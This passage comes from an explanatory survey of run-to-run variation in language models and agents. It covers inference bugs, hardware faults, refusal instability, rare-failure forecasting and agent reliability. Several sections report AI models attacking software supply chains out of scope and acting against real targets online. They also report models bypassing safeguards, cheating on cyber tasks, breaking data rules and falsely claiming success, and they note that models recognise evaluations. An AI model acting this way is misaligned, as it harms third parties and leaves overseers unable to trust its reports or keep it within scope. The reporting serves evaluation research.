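The remaining bug began with a difference in rounding. Anthropic's software computed token probabilities in BF16, but the compiler, which translates the code for the company's Google chips, had converted some operations to FP32. Two parts of the program could then identify different tokens as the most likely, and the top token was sometimes dropped from the candidates. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 it fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which exposed a separate error in a fast method for finding the most likely tokens. This method returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes.

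A missing top token is far more damaging than a rounding error in its logit. If the top token has a probability of 99 percent, rounding will almost never change the choice, but removing it leaves the software to pick from the remaining 1 percent. The bug was also hard to reproduce, because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the result depended on whether debugging tools were switched on.

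Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline in quality that users reported. The company blames noisy evaluations and says that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Anthropic replaced the fast method with an exact one, moved some more operations to FP32, and began developing tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones.

### Faults in the chips

A defective chip can return a wrong number without an error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* that Meta blamed it for six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. The defects often show up only under certain loads or at certain temperatures. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM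 Training* (2026) notes that the errors can get past error-correcting codes, the standard protection for computer memory.

Ma and colleagues took 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and paired each with a healthy one running the same training program. They fixed the order of every operation, so healthy machines agreed exactly and any difference had to come from a fault. To stop errors from building up, they replaced each wrong result with the correct one before the next step.

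Three of the 15 machines produced no errors in this test. On the worst machine, an average of 2.9 percent of the values from the attention layers' forward pass were wrong, but on all but two machines the average was fewer than 1 in 60,000. The errors came in bursts. At the worst moment on one machine, the wrong values differed from the correct ones by an average of more than 100 times the correct value. By comparison, rounding to BF16 changes a number by less than 1 percent.

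The effect on a single training step was much smaller. Training adjusts a model's weights according to a list of numbers called the gradient, and the error never exceeded 5.1 percent of the gradient's overall size. Over many steps, the weights drifted away from those on the healthy machine, although the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, stayed close to normal. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, most performed about as well as those fine-tuned on healthy hardware. On some machines, however, the loss suddenly jumped, and in a few cases this ruined the model.

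*LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent GPU faults, similarly found that the training loss often looked normal while the computation was corrupt, but that the same class of fault could also make training collapse. The outcome depended heavily on which machine was faulty and where in the chip the fault lay.

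## Are refusals and other safety behaviours stable from run to run?

Language models treat most harmful requests the same way every time, but a sizeable minority get a refusal in one run and some help in another. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured this with 876 harmful requests from two standard safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench. The requests used no tricks to get round the models' training. Each of four open-weight models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, answered every request 20 times, at four temperatures with five seeds each, giving 70,080 responses.

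An AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The table gives the percentage of requests whose label changed at least once.

| Model | T = 0 (5 runs) | T = 0.3 (5 runs) | T = 0.7 (5 runs) | T = 1 (5 runs) | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
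| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |

Averaged over the models, the flip rate within one temperature rose from 7.8 percent at temperature 0 to 19.4 percent at temperature 1.

The last column is higher partly because it covers more runs, and one odd response out of 20 is enough for a request to count. If a model refuses a request 95 percent of the time, the chance that at least one run differs from the others is 9.5 percent for two runs, 23 percent for five and 64 percent for 20. Larsen also counted the requests for which fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the most common label. These made up 6.7 percent of requests for Gemma and 10 to 12 percent for the other three models.

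Stability depended heavily on the subject of the request. An average of 99 percent of responses had the most common label for the 15 requests about self-harm, compared with only 57 percent for the 112 requests about copyright, such as reproducing a protected text. Larsen suggests that training gives models clear guidance on self-harm, but not on whether copying a text counts as harm. About 100 of the copyright requests were below the 16-of-20 threshold, so most of the unstable requests for any of the models would be about copyright rather than dangerous help.

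Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, so the categories are rough. The figures also imply more unstable requests than Larsen reports for any single model, unless some requests belong to two categories. The figures are therefore better evidence for the order of the categories than for exact rates.

### How many of the flips come from the judge?

A label can change because the response changed or because the judge's decision did. Larsen had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the responses of two of the models. The judges agreed on 89.1 percent of them, but most were plain refusals, which are easy to agree on. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement. The judges often disagreed about the responses that matter most. Of the 2,915 that Haiku labelled as full compliance, Llama labelled 940 as refusals.

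Haiku, the judge, also ran at its default temperature of 1, so its verdicts varied. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 wrote identical text in all five runs for 154 requests, but Haiku still gave mixed labels for nine of them. The judge alone therefore caused at least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0. For Llama 3.1 8B, Haiku gave mixed labels for only one of the 643 requests with identical text.

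The flip rate also depends on the number of labels. The average over 20 runs falls from 24.9 percent to 17.8 percent if partial help counts as compliance, and to 11.4 percent if it counts as refusal. The 11.4 percent figure means that about one request in nine got full compliance in some runs and partial help or refusal in others. Keeping only the responses on which both judges agreed lowered the rate for the two models from 26.8 to 17.5 percent, although this filter may also remove real borderline cases.

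Most safety tests run each request once. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label of all 20 runs in 92.5 percent of cases, and the majority of three responses matched it in 95.1 percent. At a fixed temperature, a single response matched the majority of five runs in 98.7 percent of cases at temperature 0 and 90.3 percent at temperature 1. Larsen recommends more samples at higher temperatures. But the majority label can hide occasional compliance with a dangerous request. A model that complies one time in 20 has a majority label of refusal, and there is a 36 percent chance that 20 runs contain no compliance.

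### Changing only the batch

Larsen's flips at temperature 0 reflect both numerical variation and judge noise. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, studied numerical variation by using greedy decoding and changing only how the server batched requests. The first experiment used three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and batches of 1 to 32 requests. Under automatic scoring, 0.51 percent of the results on safety prompts changed, compared with 0.14 percent on ordinary test questions.

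Most of these changes were false alarms. A reviewer read 63 candidate cases and found only 17 real flips, which lowers the rate to about 0.16 percent. In many of the other cases, the model had reworded its refusal and the scorer had misread it.

A larger experiment with 15 models found that results changed at rates between 0 and 2.39 percent, and that safety results changed about as often as others. It used automatic scoring, so the true rates are probably lower. Models whose text changed more also had more refusal flips, with a correlation of 0.91. The type of safety training a model had made no detectable difference.

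The flips had no consistent direction across experiments. In the 15-model experiment, 159 went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way. In a separate test that varied which other requests shared the batch, 28 of 31 flips went towards the less safe reply, but shared batching could be confirmed from the server logs in only 22 percent of cases.

Kadadekar then reran 55 cases that had changed earlier. With standard kernels, 22 flipped again, while batch-invariant kernels produced no flips and no changes in the text. This is good evidence that rounding caused those flips, but it doesn't show how common they are elsewhere, because the rate depends on the setup. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that some input sizes are batch-invariant by accident, so a test on sequences of 512 tokens could show no variation.

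Larsen's rates at temperature 0 are far above 0.16 percent, but the two studies are hard to compare because Larsen used three labels, five runs and a noisy judge. Both studies have a single author and tested small models, and there seems to be no similar test of refusals that changes only the type of chip. Still, their results suggest that sampling flips many more refusals than rounding does.

### One case in ten thousand

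For the most dangerous requests, even a very rare failure can matter. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in n runs is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure on each run, a test of 100 runs has a 1 percent chance of finding a failure, and a test of 1,000 runs has a 9.5 percent chance. A test of 10,000 runs finds one failure on average, but its chance of finding any is only 63 percent because some tests find more than one. A service that handles a million such requests would produce about 100 failures on average.

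By the same formula, n runs without a failure are still compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with any failure rate up to about 3/n. After 100 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs.

Real requests don't all carry the same risk. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability that a given request produces a certain behaviour its elicitation probability, pᵢ. The chance of at least one case over n requests, each run once, is then

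1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one failure across many requests can be high even if the chance for each request, pᵢ, is low. An average failure rate of 1 in 10,000 can mean that every request fails once in 10,000 runs, or that one request in 10,000 fails every time and the rest never do. Chance affects the outcome only in the first case. In the second, rerunning old test requests finds nothing new, and only testing a wider range of requests will expose the failure.

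### Forecasting failures from a small test

Jones and colleagues estimate risks at a scale too large to test by looking at how the highest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of requests. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one request in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for large n the logarithm of Q(n) often follows a power law:

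−log Q(n) ≈ C · n^(−k)

The constants C and k come from the ten riskiest requests in the test. Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk in size from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75, and the power law implies the same factor for each further tenfold increase in the number of requests. The forecast for one request in 10,000 is then 10^(−2.25), or 0.6 percent, and for one in 100,000 it is 10^(−1.69), or 2 percent. A test of 1,000 requests could support this forecast even if every response was harmless, because the forecast uses the requests' elicitation probabilities.

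Researchers tested this forecasting method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for information about dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Over a broader set of forecasts for the riskiest request, 72 percent were that close and 34 percent were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the requests instead of just the riskiest ones, underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time.

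Most of these tests used the probability of one harmful text, which takes a single pass to calculate. A smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku drew at least 100 responses to each request and searched them for keywords. In 75 percent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

Jones and colleagues also forecast whether any system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model) would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the probability under the worst system prompt were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 on questions where no prompt in the small test had pushed the probability above one half, which is where forecasts are most needed. The researchers caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended situations.

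The forecasts cover at most a thousandfold increase in scale and assume that future requests resemble those in the test. People looking for weaknesses will change their requests, so real use may be riskier than forecast. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to measure very small elicitation probabilities more accurately, which could improve the method's inputs.

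### How developers report refusals in the newest models

For the most capable models, the published figures are mainly averages over many requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives refusal rates on a fixed set of hostile prompts, with 95 percent confidence intervals. It also reports that resistance to malicious instructions hidden in third-party content rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent. Such an average doesn't show whether the same cases make up the remaining 0.21 percent on every run.

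One of OpenAI's tests comes closer to measuring reliability. An automated attacker gets n attempts at each case, and the model passes only if it never gives unsafe help. If each attempt independently had a 99 percent chance of a safe reply, the model would pass about 90 percent of cases with ten attempts and 37 percent with 100. If the same 1 percent of cases always failed and the rest never did, it would pass 99 percent with any number of attempts. But the attacker changes its approach between attempts, so the result reflects both sampling variation and differences between attacks.

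The system card also describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour, about one per 1,600 tasks, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Examples included using a credential to read private messages and bypassing a safeguard on live software. If both models did the same number of tasks, a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. In a test of 1,000 tasks, the expected numbers of flags would have been 0.6 and 1.3, too few to tell the models apart.

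### Unrequested attacks as a share of runs

Some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common in tests designed to bring them out. In September 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published results on simulated supply-chain attacks, in which harmful code gets into software that other people rely on. The models were given a security task that did not cover the software they attacked. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none. The classifiers that normally block this activity were off.

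A single run gives little information about rates like these. A model that attacks in 29.2 percent of runs has a 35 percent chance of not attacking in any of three runs. At a rate of 6.3 percent, ten runs without an attack are slightly more likely than not.

The precision of the published percentages also depends on the number of runs. If each model had 48 runs, the percentages would correspond to 14 attacks for Astra, 3 for Sol and 0 for GPT-5.5. The 95 percent intervals would then be about 18 to 43 percent for Astra and 2 to 17 percent for Sol, and GPT-5.5's true rate could be as high as about 6 percent. Astra's attack rate would clearly differ from Sol's, but Sol's might not differ from GPT-5.5's.

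In July 2026, AISI ran one cyber security challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The overall rate of 8 percent is an average over models that behaved very differently, so it does not describe any one model.

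Cheating was spread more evenly across models. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives AISI's figures for five models on cyber tasks with clear rules. Claude Mythos Preview used shortcuts or prohibited actions least often, in 7.8 percent of runs, and GPT-5.4 most often, in 14.1 percent (67 of 475). GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 11.4 and 12.6 percent. If these other two OpenAI models had about as many runs as GPT-5.4, the differences among the three could easily be due to chance.

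### What does a rate show about a model's disposition?

One run in which a model attacks an out-of-scope target is enough to show that it sometimes does so without being asked, at least under those conditions, even if other runs go differently. Repeated runs show how often it happens, and a clear difference in rates between two models under the same conditions is evidence that one is more prone to it.

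But how often a model misbehaves depends on the test as well as the model. Astra completed supply-chain attacks more than four times as often as Sol in AISI's attack test, but received about half as many serious flags as Sol in OpenAI's programming simulation. GPT-5.5 completed no supply-chain attacks but cheated about as often as Sol. These tests may not all measure the same tendency to misbehave.

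Details of the setup can also change the attack rate. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. Flatly refusing permission might well have lowered the rate. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still completed attacks, but only occasionally. OpenAI points out that the instructions in the July incident did not explain how the agents could and could not use their internet access, and AISI names this as a possible contributing cause.

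A count of completed attacks also reflects both willingness and skill, because a weaker model may attempt an attack and fail. Sol is a weaker attacker than Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run and Sol never did. Skill can't fully explain the supply-chain results, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in various unsanctioned attack activities more often than the older models.

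The hardest problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently, and more runs don't help because they repeat the same bias. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found that Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation. The newsletter Transformer quotes Apollo's conclusion that low rates of misbehaviour therefore "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment. High rates may also mislead, since a model may attack more freely when it believes nothing is real. AISI calls this awareness the main limitation of its supply-chain results, but the transcripts and earlier incidents lead it to consider it possible that Astra would attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

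## Why do agents on long tasks vary between identical runs?

An agent runs a language model in a loop. The model reads the task and writes a tool call, such as a command to run or a button to click. Software carries out the call and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes the next call. A long task can take hundreds of these steps.

Each step an agent takes is subject to the same sampling and numerical variation as an ordinary reply, and the environment adds more. A web page may load more slowly, or a search may return its results in a different order. What the environment returns becomes part of the model's input, so a difference there can change the next step even if the model's calculations repeat exactly.

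Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the combined effect on SWE-bench Verified. They ran six coding agents on all 500 tasks, ten times at each of two temperatures, or 60,000 runs in all. Each agent paired one of three open-weight models with one of two harnesses, the programs that pass text between a model and its tools. An agent's best and worst scores under the same settings differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

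### Succeeding every time

An agent that completes a task once may fail at it the next time. The measure pass^k is the probability that k independent runs of a task all succeed, averaged over N tasks:

pass^k = (p₁ᵏ + p₂ᵏ + … + p_Nᵏ) / N

Here pᵢ is the probability that one run of task i succeeds. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) credits the measure to Yao and colleagues (2024). The table compares three imaginary agents that each succeed in 75 percent of runs.

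| Runs (k) | Every task at 0.75 | Half the tasks at 1, half at 0.5 | Three quarters at 1, the rest at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 56% | 63% | 75% |
| 4 | 32% | 53% | 75% |
| 10 | 6% | 50% | 75% |

An average score of 75 percent is compatible with any pass^4 between 32 and 75 percent. If every task has a 0.75 probability of success, pass^4 is 0.75⁴, or 32 percent. If half the tasks always succeed and the other half succeed half the time, pass^4 is (1 + 0.5⁴) / 2, or 53 percent.

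Researchers have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. They calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With three successes in five runs, three of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate for k = 2 is 30 percent. Squaring the observed success rate of 3/5 would give 36 percent, but this method overestimates pass^k on average.

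The gap between pass^1 and pass^2 is half the share of tasks that flip between two runs. In the ComponentBench test, 17.3 percent of tasks flipped, so the share that GPT-5 mini passed in both runs was 8.6 points lower than the share it passed in each run.

A companion measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of a GPT-4 agent on a smaller set of software tasks. The agent solved an average of 17.9 percent of the tasks per run, with a standard deviation of only 0.5 percentage points, but it solved 32.7 percent in at least one run. An average run therefore solved about 55 percent of the tasks that the agent solved at least once.

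In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) tested a coding agent based on the model GLM-5.1 on 16 programming scenarios, each with a polite and a rude simulated user. They ran each of the 32 combinations five times. The agent passed the automatic checks every time on 15 combinations, never on one, and only some of the time on the other 16. The table compares this agent with two from Bjarnason and colleagues. Its last two columns are calculated from the one-run rate. One assumes that all tasks are equally hard, and the other that their difficulty follows the U-shaped curve Wang found for single answers.

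| Agent | At least one of five runs | One run | All five runs | All five, if equally hard | All five, if U-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 52.9% | 34.4% | 15.5% | 0.5% | 13% |
| Devstral-2 | 76.2% | 63.5% | 49.1% | 10% | 38% |
| GLM-5.1 | 96.9% | 72.5% | 46.9% | 20% | 50% |

Like models answering single questions, these agents nearly always succeed at some tasks and nearly always fail at others. Assuming that all tasks are equally difficult therefore predicts far too few tasks with five successes. The U-shaped curve comes much closer, although Devstral-2 was more consistent than the curve predicts.

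Podivilov and colleagues also combine the pass rate with five scores from an AI judge into an overall quality index. The index averaged 67.3 out of 100 over the five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. The counts above imply a larger standard deviation for the pass rate alone, about 6 points, but the pass rate makes up only a sixth of the index.

### Do newer agents vary less?

The most recent agents still give different results when they repeat the same task. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran each of five agents five times on 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a test based on long professional assignments. They sorted each result into pass, partial credit or fail. The category changed at least once for 18 percent of tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 percent with Claude Opus 5, 24 percent with Muse Spark 1.2, 28 percent with Gemini 3.6 Flash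 and 46 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

These rates are uncertain. In another set of five runs on 87 tasks, including the same 50, Sonnet's results changed category on only 25 percent of the tasks. At that rate, about 13 tasks should have varied in the 50-task runs, but 23 did. Chance would rarely produce a gap this large, so the service or the setup may have differed between the two sets.

Sediqin and colleagues also examined five runs per task from the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a command line. Depending on the model, 27 to 42 percent of the 66 tasks had both passes and failures. The five models had 180 first-run passes in total, and in 68 of those cases the model failed the same task at least once in the later runs. Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 13 of the 47 tasks it had first passed, and Claude Fable 5.1 on 21 of 43. The entrants chose their own harnesses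 and settings, so the differences between models may have causes other than the models themselves.

### What changes from one run to the next?

Agents often use the same tools in the same order but give them different inputs. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The simulated tools always gave the same result for the same input, so all the variation came from the models, which ran at temperature 1.

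To score the similarity of two tool sequences, Yagubyan counts the edits needed to turn one into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from one. If one run searches the email, looks up a contact and creates an event, and another skips the lookup, the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. For the inputs, Yagubyan divides the number of shared settings by the number of distinct settings at each step. Two calendar events with the same date and guest but different titles share two of four distinct settings and score 0.5.

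Similarity between runs averaged 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for tool inputs. The two scores are not directly comparable because their scales differ, and the input score also falls when the tools differ. If one run makes an extra call early on, later steps no longer line up, and many of them score zero. The final messages to the user matched word for word less than 5 percent of the time.

Differences in tools mattered more for success than differences in inputs. Agents completed 90 percent of runs correctly in the half of cases with the most similar tool sequences, and 61 percent in the other half. Yagubyan found no significant link between success and the similarity of the inputs, and considers variation in inputs harmless. Many of the input differences were trivial, such as writing "alice" instead of "Alice".

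In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested agents that read de-identified records of real patients and order tests, drugs and referrals. They ran two small open-weight models, compressed to 4 bits, five times on each of 50 tasks at temperatures 0.05 and 0.7. At 0.7, Llama-3.1-8B placed an order in at least one run of 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs on all 43. On 26 of these, some runs placed an order and others placed none. On 28, the orders differed in clinical content, such as a dose or the substance to measure.

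Much of this variation did not show up in the pass-or-fail results. In 22 of the 43 tasks, all five runs failed, so the result stayed the same even though the orders changed. These models passed only 18 to 31 percent of runs, and a better model would probably vary less. At temperature 0.05, neither model's orders differed in clinical content between runs on any task, although some went to different parts of the record system.

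Partial scores can also vary a lot. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), an agent attempted one business task three times, with the software reset to the same starting state each time, and its scores ranged from 0 to 0.679. The variation was largest on tasks that involved several applications, which the paper attributes to the greater number of decisions where runs can diverge.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied a single task in much more depth. Coding agents had to improve a program that predicts flight delays. The programs were scored on a hidden set of a million flights, by the probability that they rank a late flight above a punctual one. Three agents with two models each made 52 attempts. The average scores of the six combinations differed by at most 0.0095, while the typical standard deviation between runs of the same combination was 0.0107.

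In a comparison of two of the agents on the same model with three runs each, the weaker one would come out ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that 39 to 113 runs of each agent would be needed for the largest differences between agents on a single model in the later comparison of two GLM models.

Ten of the 312 runs also took a different approach and broke the task's data rules, for instance by training on data reserved for evaluation. These ten included the seven highest scores. A user who kept only the highest-scoring of several attempts would therefore be more likely to get one that broke the rules.

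### Does removing randomness help?

Bjarnason and colleagues found that the coding agents they tested varied about as much between runs at temperature 0 as they did with sampling. For DeepSWE-preview with the simpler harness, the standard deviation between runs was 1.0 point at both temperature 1 and temperature 0. If the runs were independent and task difficulty followed a U-shaped distribution, the expected standard deviation at temperature 0 would be about 1.3 points.

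Numerical variation early in a run could explain much of the difference between identical runs on long tasks. But Bellibatlu and colleagues found that greedy decoding repeated exactly on their own system, so they tested a temperature of 0.05 instead of zero.

Greedy decoding also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score with the simpler harness, from 31.4 percent at temperature 1 to 20.4 percent at temperature 0. Devstral-2 scored about the same at temperatures 0.2 and 0.

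Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed numerical variation as well. They ran three small models with greedy decoding and batch-invariant kernels on OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop software. The table gives the average percentage of tasks that succeeded in a single run and the percentage that succeeded in all three runs.

| Model | Sampling, one run | Sampling, all three | Deterministic, one run | Deterministic, all three |
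|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 16.6 |
| OpenCUA | 22.6 | 12.5 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.3 | 15.2 | 29.0 | 20.5 |

The last two columns would be equal if the agent and the computer it operated had behaved identically in every run. They differ by 8 to 13 points, compared with 10 to 11 points under sampling. The remaining variation must come from the environment, unless part of the setup was not fully deterministic. For example, if a window opens a moment later, the screenshot changes, and even a deterministic model can then reply differently.

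Larger models were also somewhat sensitive to the environment. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the screen, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three runs fell from 61.2 to 55.7 percent. GPT-5's share fell from 45.4 to 41.6 percent, but that drop was not statistically significant, and Kimi K2.5's share hardly changed.

### Unclear instructions and different plans

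A vague instruction can have several reasonable interpretations, and an agent may choose a different one on each run. In Yagubyan's tests, requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow" had an average input similarity of 0.52, compared with 0.72 for clearly specified tasks.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested this by rewriting OSWorld instructions to state what the grading program would check. The share of tasks that succeeded in all three runs rose from 45.4 to 57.6 percent for GPT-5, from 61.2 to 67.3 percent for Claude, and from 35.7 to 38.2 percent for Kimi.

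Part of this gain came from the models succeeding more often overall, so the gap between a model's success rate on a single run and its rate of succeeding on all three is a better measure of consistency. This gap narrowed from 9.0 to 5.8 points for Claude and from 12.2 to 10.5 for GPT-5, but widened from 15.1 to 17.3 for Kimi. Clearer instructions therefore helped all three models succeed, but made only two of them more consistent by this measure.

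Even with clarified instructions, an agent can choose different plans on different runs. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gave each agent a plan based on what had worked and failed in its earlier runs, and refined it after further runs. GPT-5's rate of three successes rose from 57.6 to 65.1 percent and Kimi's from 38.2 to 42.4 percent, while Claude's fell from 67.3 to 66.2 percent. In the earlier test with the small models, adding a fixed plan written before any attempt improved little on deterministic decoding alone, except with Qwen, where it made up for the loss from deterministic decoding. Using the same plan every time is therefore not enough if the plan is fragile.

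Runs usually begin to differ early. Yagubyan found that 60 percent of first differences in tool use came within the first two steps, though many of the tasks took only two or three steps. In the much longer coding runs, Bjarnason and colleagues often found the first different token within the first few percent of the text.

The first token that differs between two runs may not be the one that changes the outcome. In the test by Karvonen and colleagues, 15 to 24 percent of tokens differed when only the seed changed. At that rate, two sampled runs would usually differ within the first ten tokens, often in wording. Finding the decision that made one run fail would require changing individual steps and rerunning the rest, as Bigelow and colleagues did with single answers.

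### Do errors compound?

A common argument holds that agents must fail at long tasks because small errors add up. If each step goes wrong with probability e, the probability that all n steps succeed is

P(success) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1 percent per step, this gives:

| Steps | Success | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 17% |
| 69 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 13% | 23% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 1.3% |

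Under this formula, results vary most on tasks near the limit of what the agent can do, because the agent nearly always succeeds at much shorter tasks and nearly always fails at much longer ones. The agent is exactly as likely to succeed four times in a row at a task as to succeed once at a task four times as long.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to make a more optimistic point. The number of steps at which success falls to 50 percent is ln(0.5) / ln(1 − e), or about 0.69/e. Reducing the error rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent raises it from 69 steps to 693. A gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy per step therefore makes tasks ten times as long feasible. (Voting at each step is one way to lower e.)

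The formula assumes that every step has the same error rate, that errors are independent, and that no error can be repaired. Sinha and colleagues use these assumptions only as an illustration. Real tasks also vary in length and error rate. If every SWE-bench task had the same length and error rate, Devstral-2 would have solved about 10 percent of tasks in all five runs, instead of the 49 percent it actually solved.

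To test whether the error rate stays constant, Sinha and colleagues gave models a simple task that needs no planning. The prompt paired each word in a list with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns correctly when it answered without reasoning first. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5 percent per turn to produce this result.

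They then replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. They scored each turn by whether the model added the right number to its previous total, so an old mistake did not automatically make the next answer wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models were no less susceptible. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text also had an effect.

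This influence of earlier errors can't explain the first error, because the history contains no errors before it. If any error ruins the task, later ones don't affect success. The effect matters when errors can be repaired, because a model that has made one mistake is more likely to make another before it recovers.

Models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected. They also completed far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100, and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. Both are 2025 models, and the task, adding numbers from a list, is much simpler than most agent work.

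### Can agents repair their mistakes?

Repair changes the argument about compounding errors. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of going off course at each step, and once off course has a 10 percent chance of getting back at each step. In the long run, departures and returns balance when

(share of time on course) × 0.01 = (share of time off course) × 0.10

The agent is then on course about 91 percent of the time, however long the task. Without repair, the chance of still being on course would be 37 percent after 100 steps and close to zero after 1,000. But if earlier errors lowered the chance of repair to 1 percent per step, the agent would be on course only half the time. Some errors can't be repaired at all, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

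Feedback can make agents much more likely to recover from a failed attempt. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues let agents retry failed OSWorld tasks up to five times. The share of tasks that Kimi completed in all three runs rose from 35.7 to 49.6 percent when a simulated user reported only that the attempt had failed, and to 63.4 percent when the user also explained what was wrong. GPT-5 and Claude improved in the same way. The simulated user could see the grading results, which real users would have to work out for themselves.

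Agents don't always make good use of error messages. Podivilov and colleagues describe tests of Kimi K2.6 with garbled tool calls, which they attribute to a fault at the service provider. In 15 of 21 reviews of the tool use, the AI judge noted that the agent had repeated almost the same faulty call after a message named the missing fields, though in 20 of the 21 at least some calls eventually worked. Repeated mistakes like these violate the simple formula's assumption that errors are independent.

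An agent may also finish without noticing that anything is wrong. Sediqin and colleagues regraded the saved work from 97 tasks and compared it with each agent's closing message. Claude Opus 5 wrongly claimed success on 17 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 55. They caution that a false claim doesn't prove the agent knew it was false, but in each case the agent had stopped working on a task that still needed repair.

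Sometimes the environment hides an agent's error. In the medical test, the benchmark's software confirmed any order it could parse, without sending it to the record system. When Bellibatlu and colleagues submitted the orders to that system, it rejected those sent to one of the addresses the agents had used. The agents had received a message that these orders had succeeded, so they had no reason to try again.

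## How do image generators, classifiers and training runs respond to the same noise?

The effect of a small random difference depends largely on whether a computation feeds its results back into itself. A language model does this once per token. A classifier, which sorts an input into one of several categories, never does. An image generator typically does it a few dozen times per image, and a training run may do it tens of thousands of times or more.

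### From noise to an image

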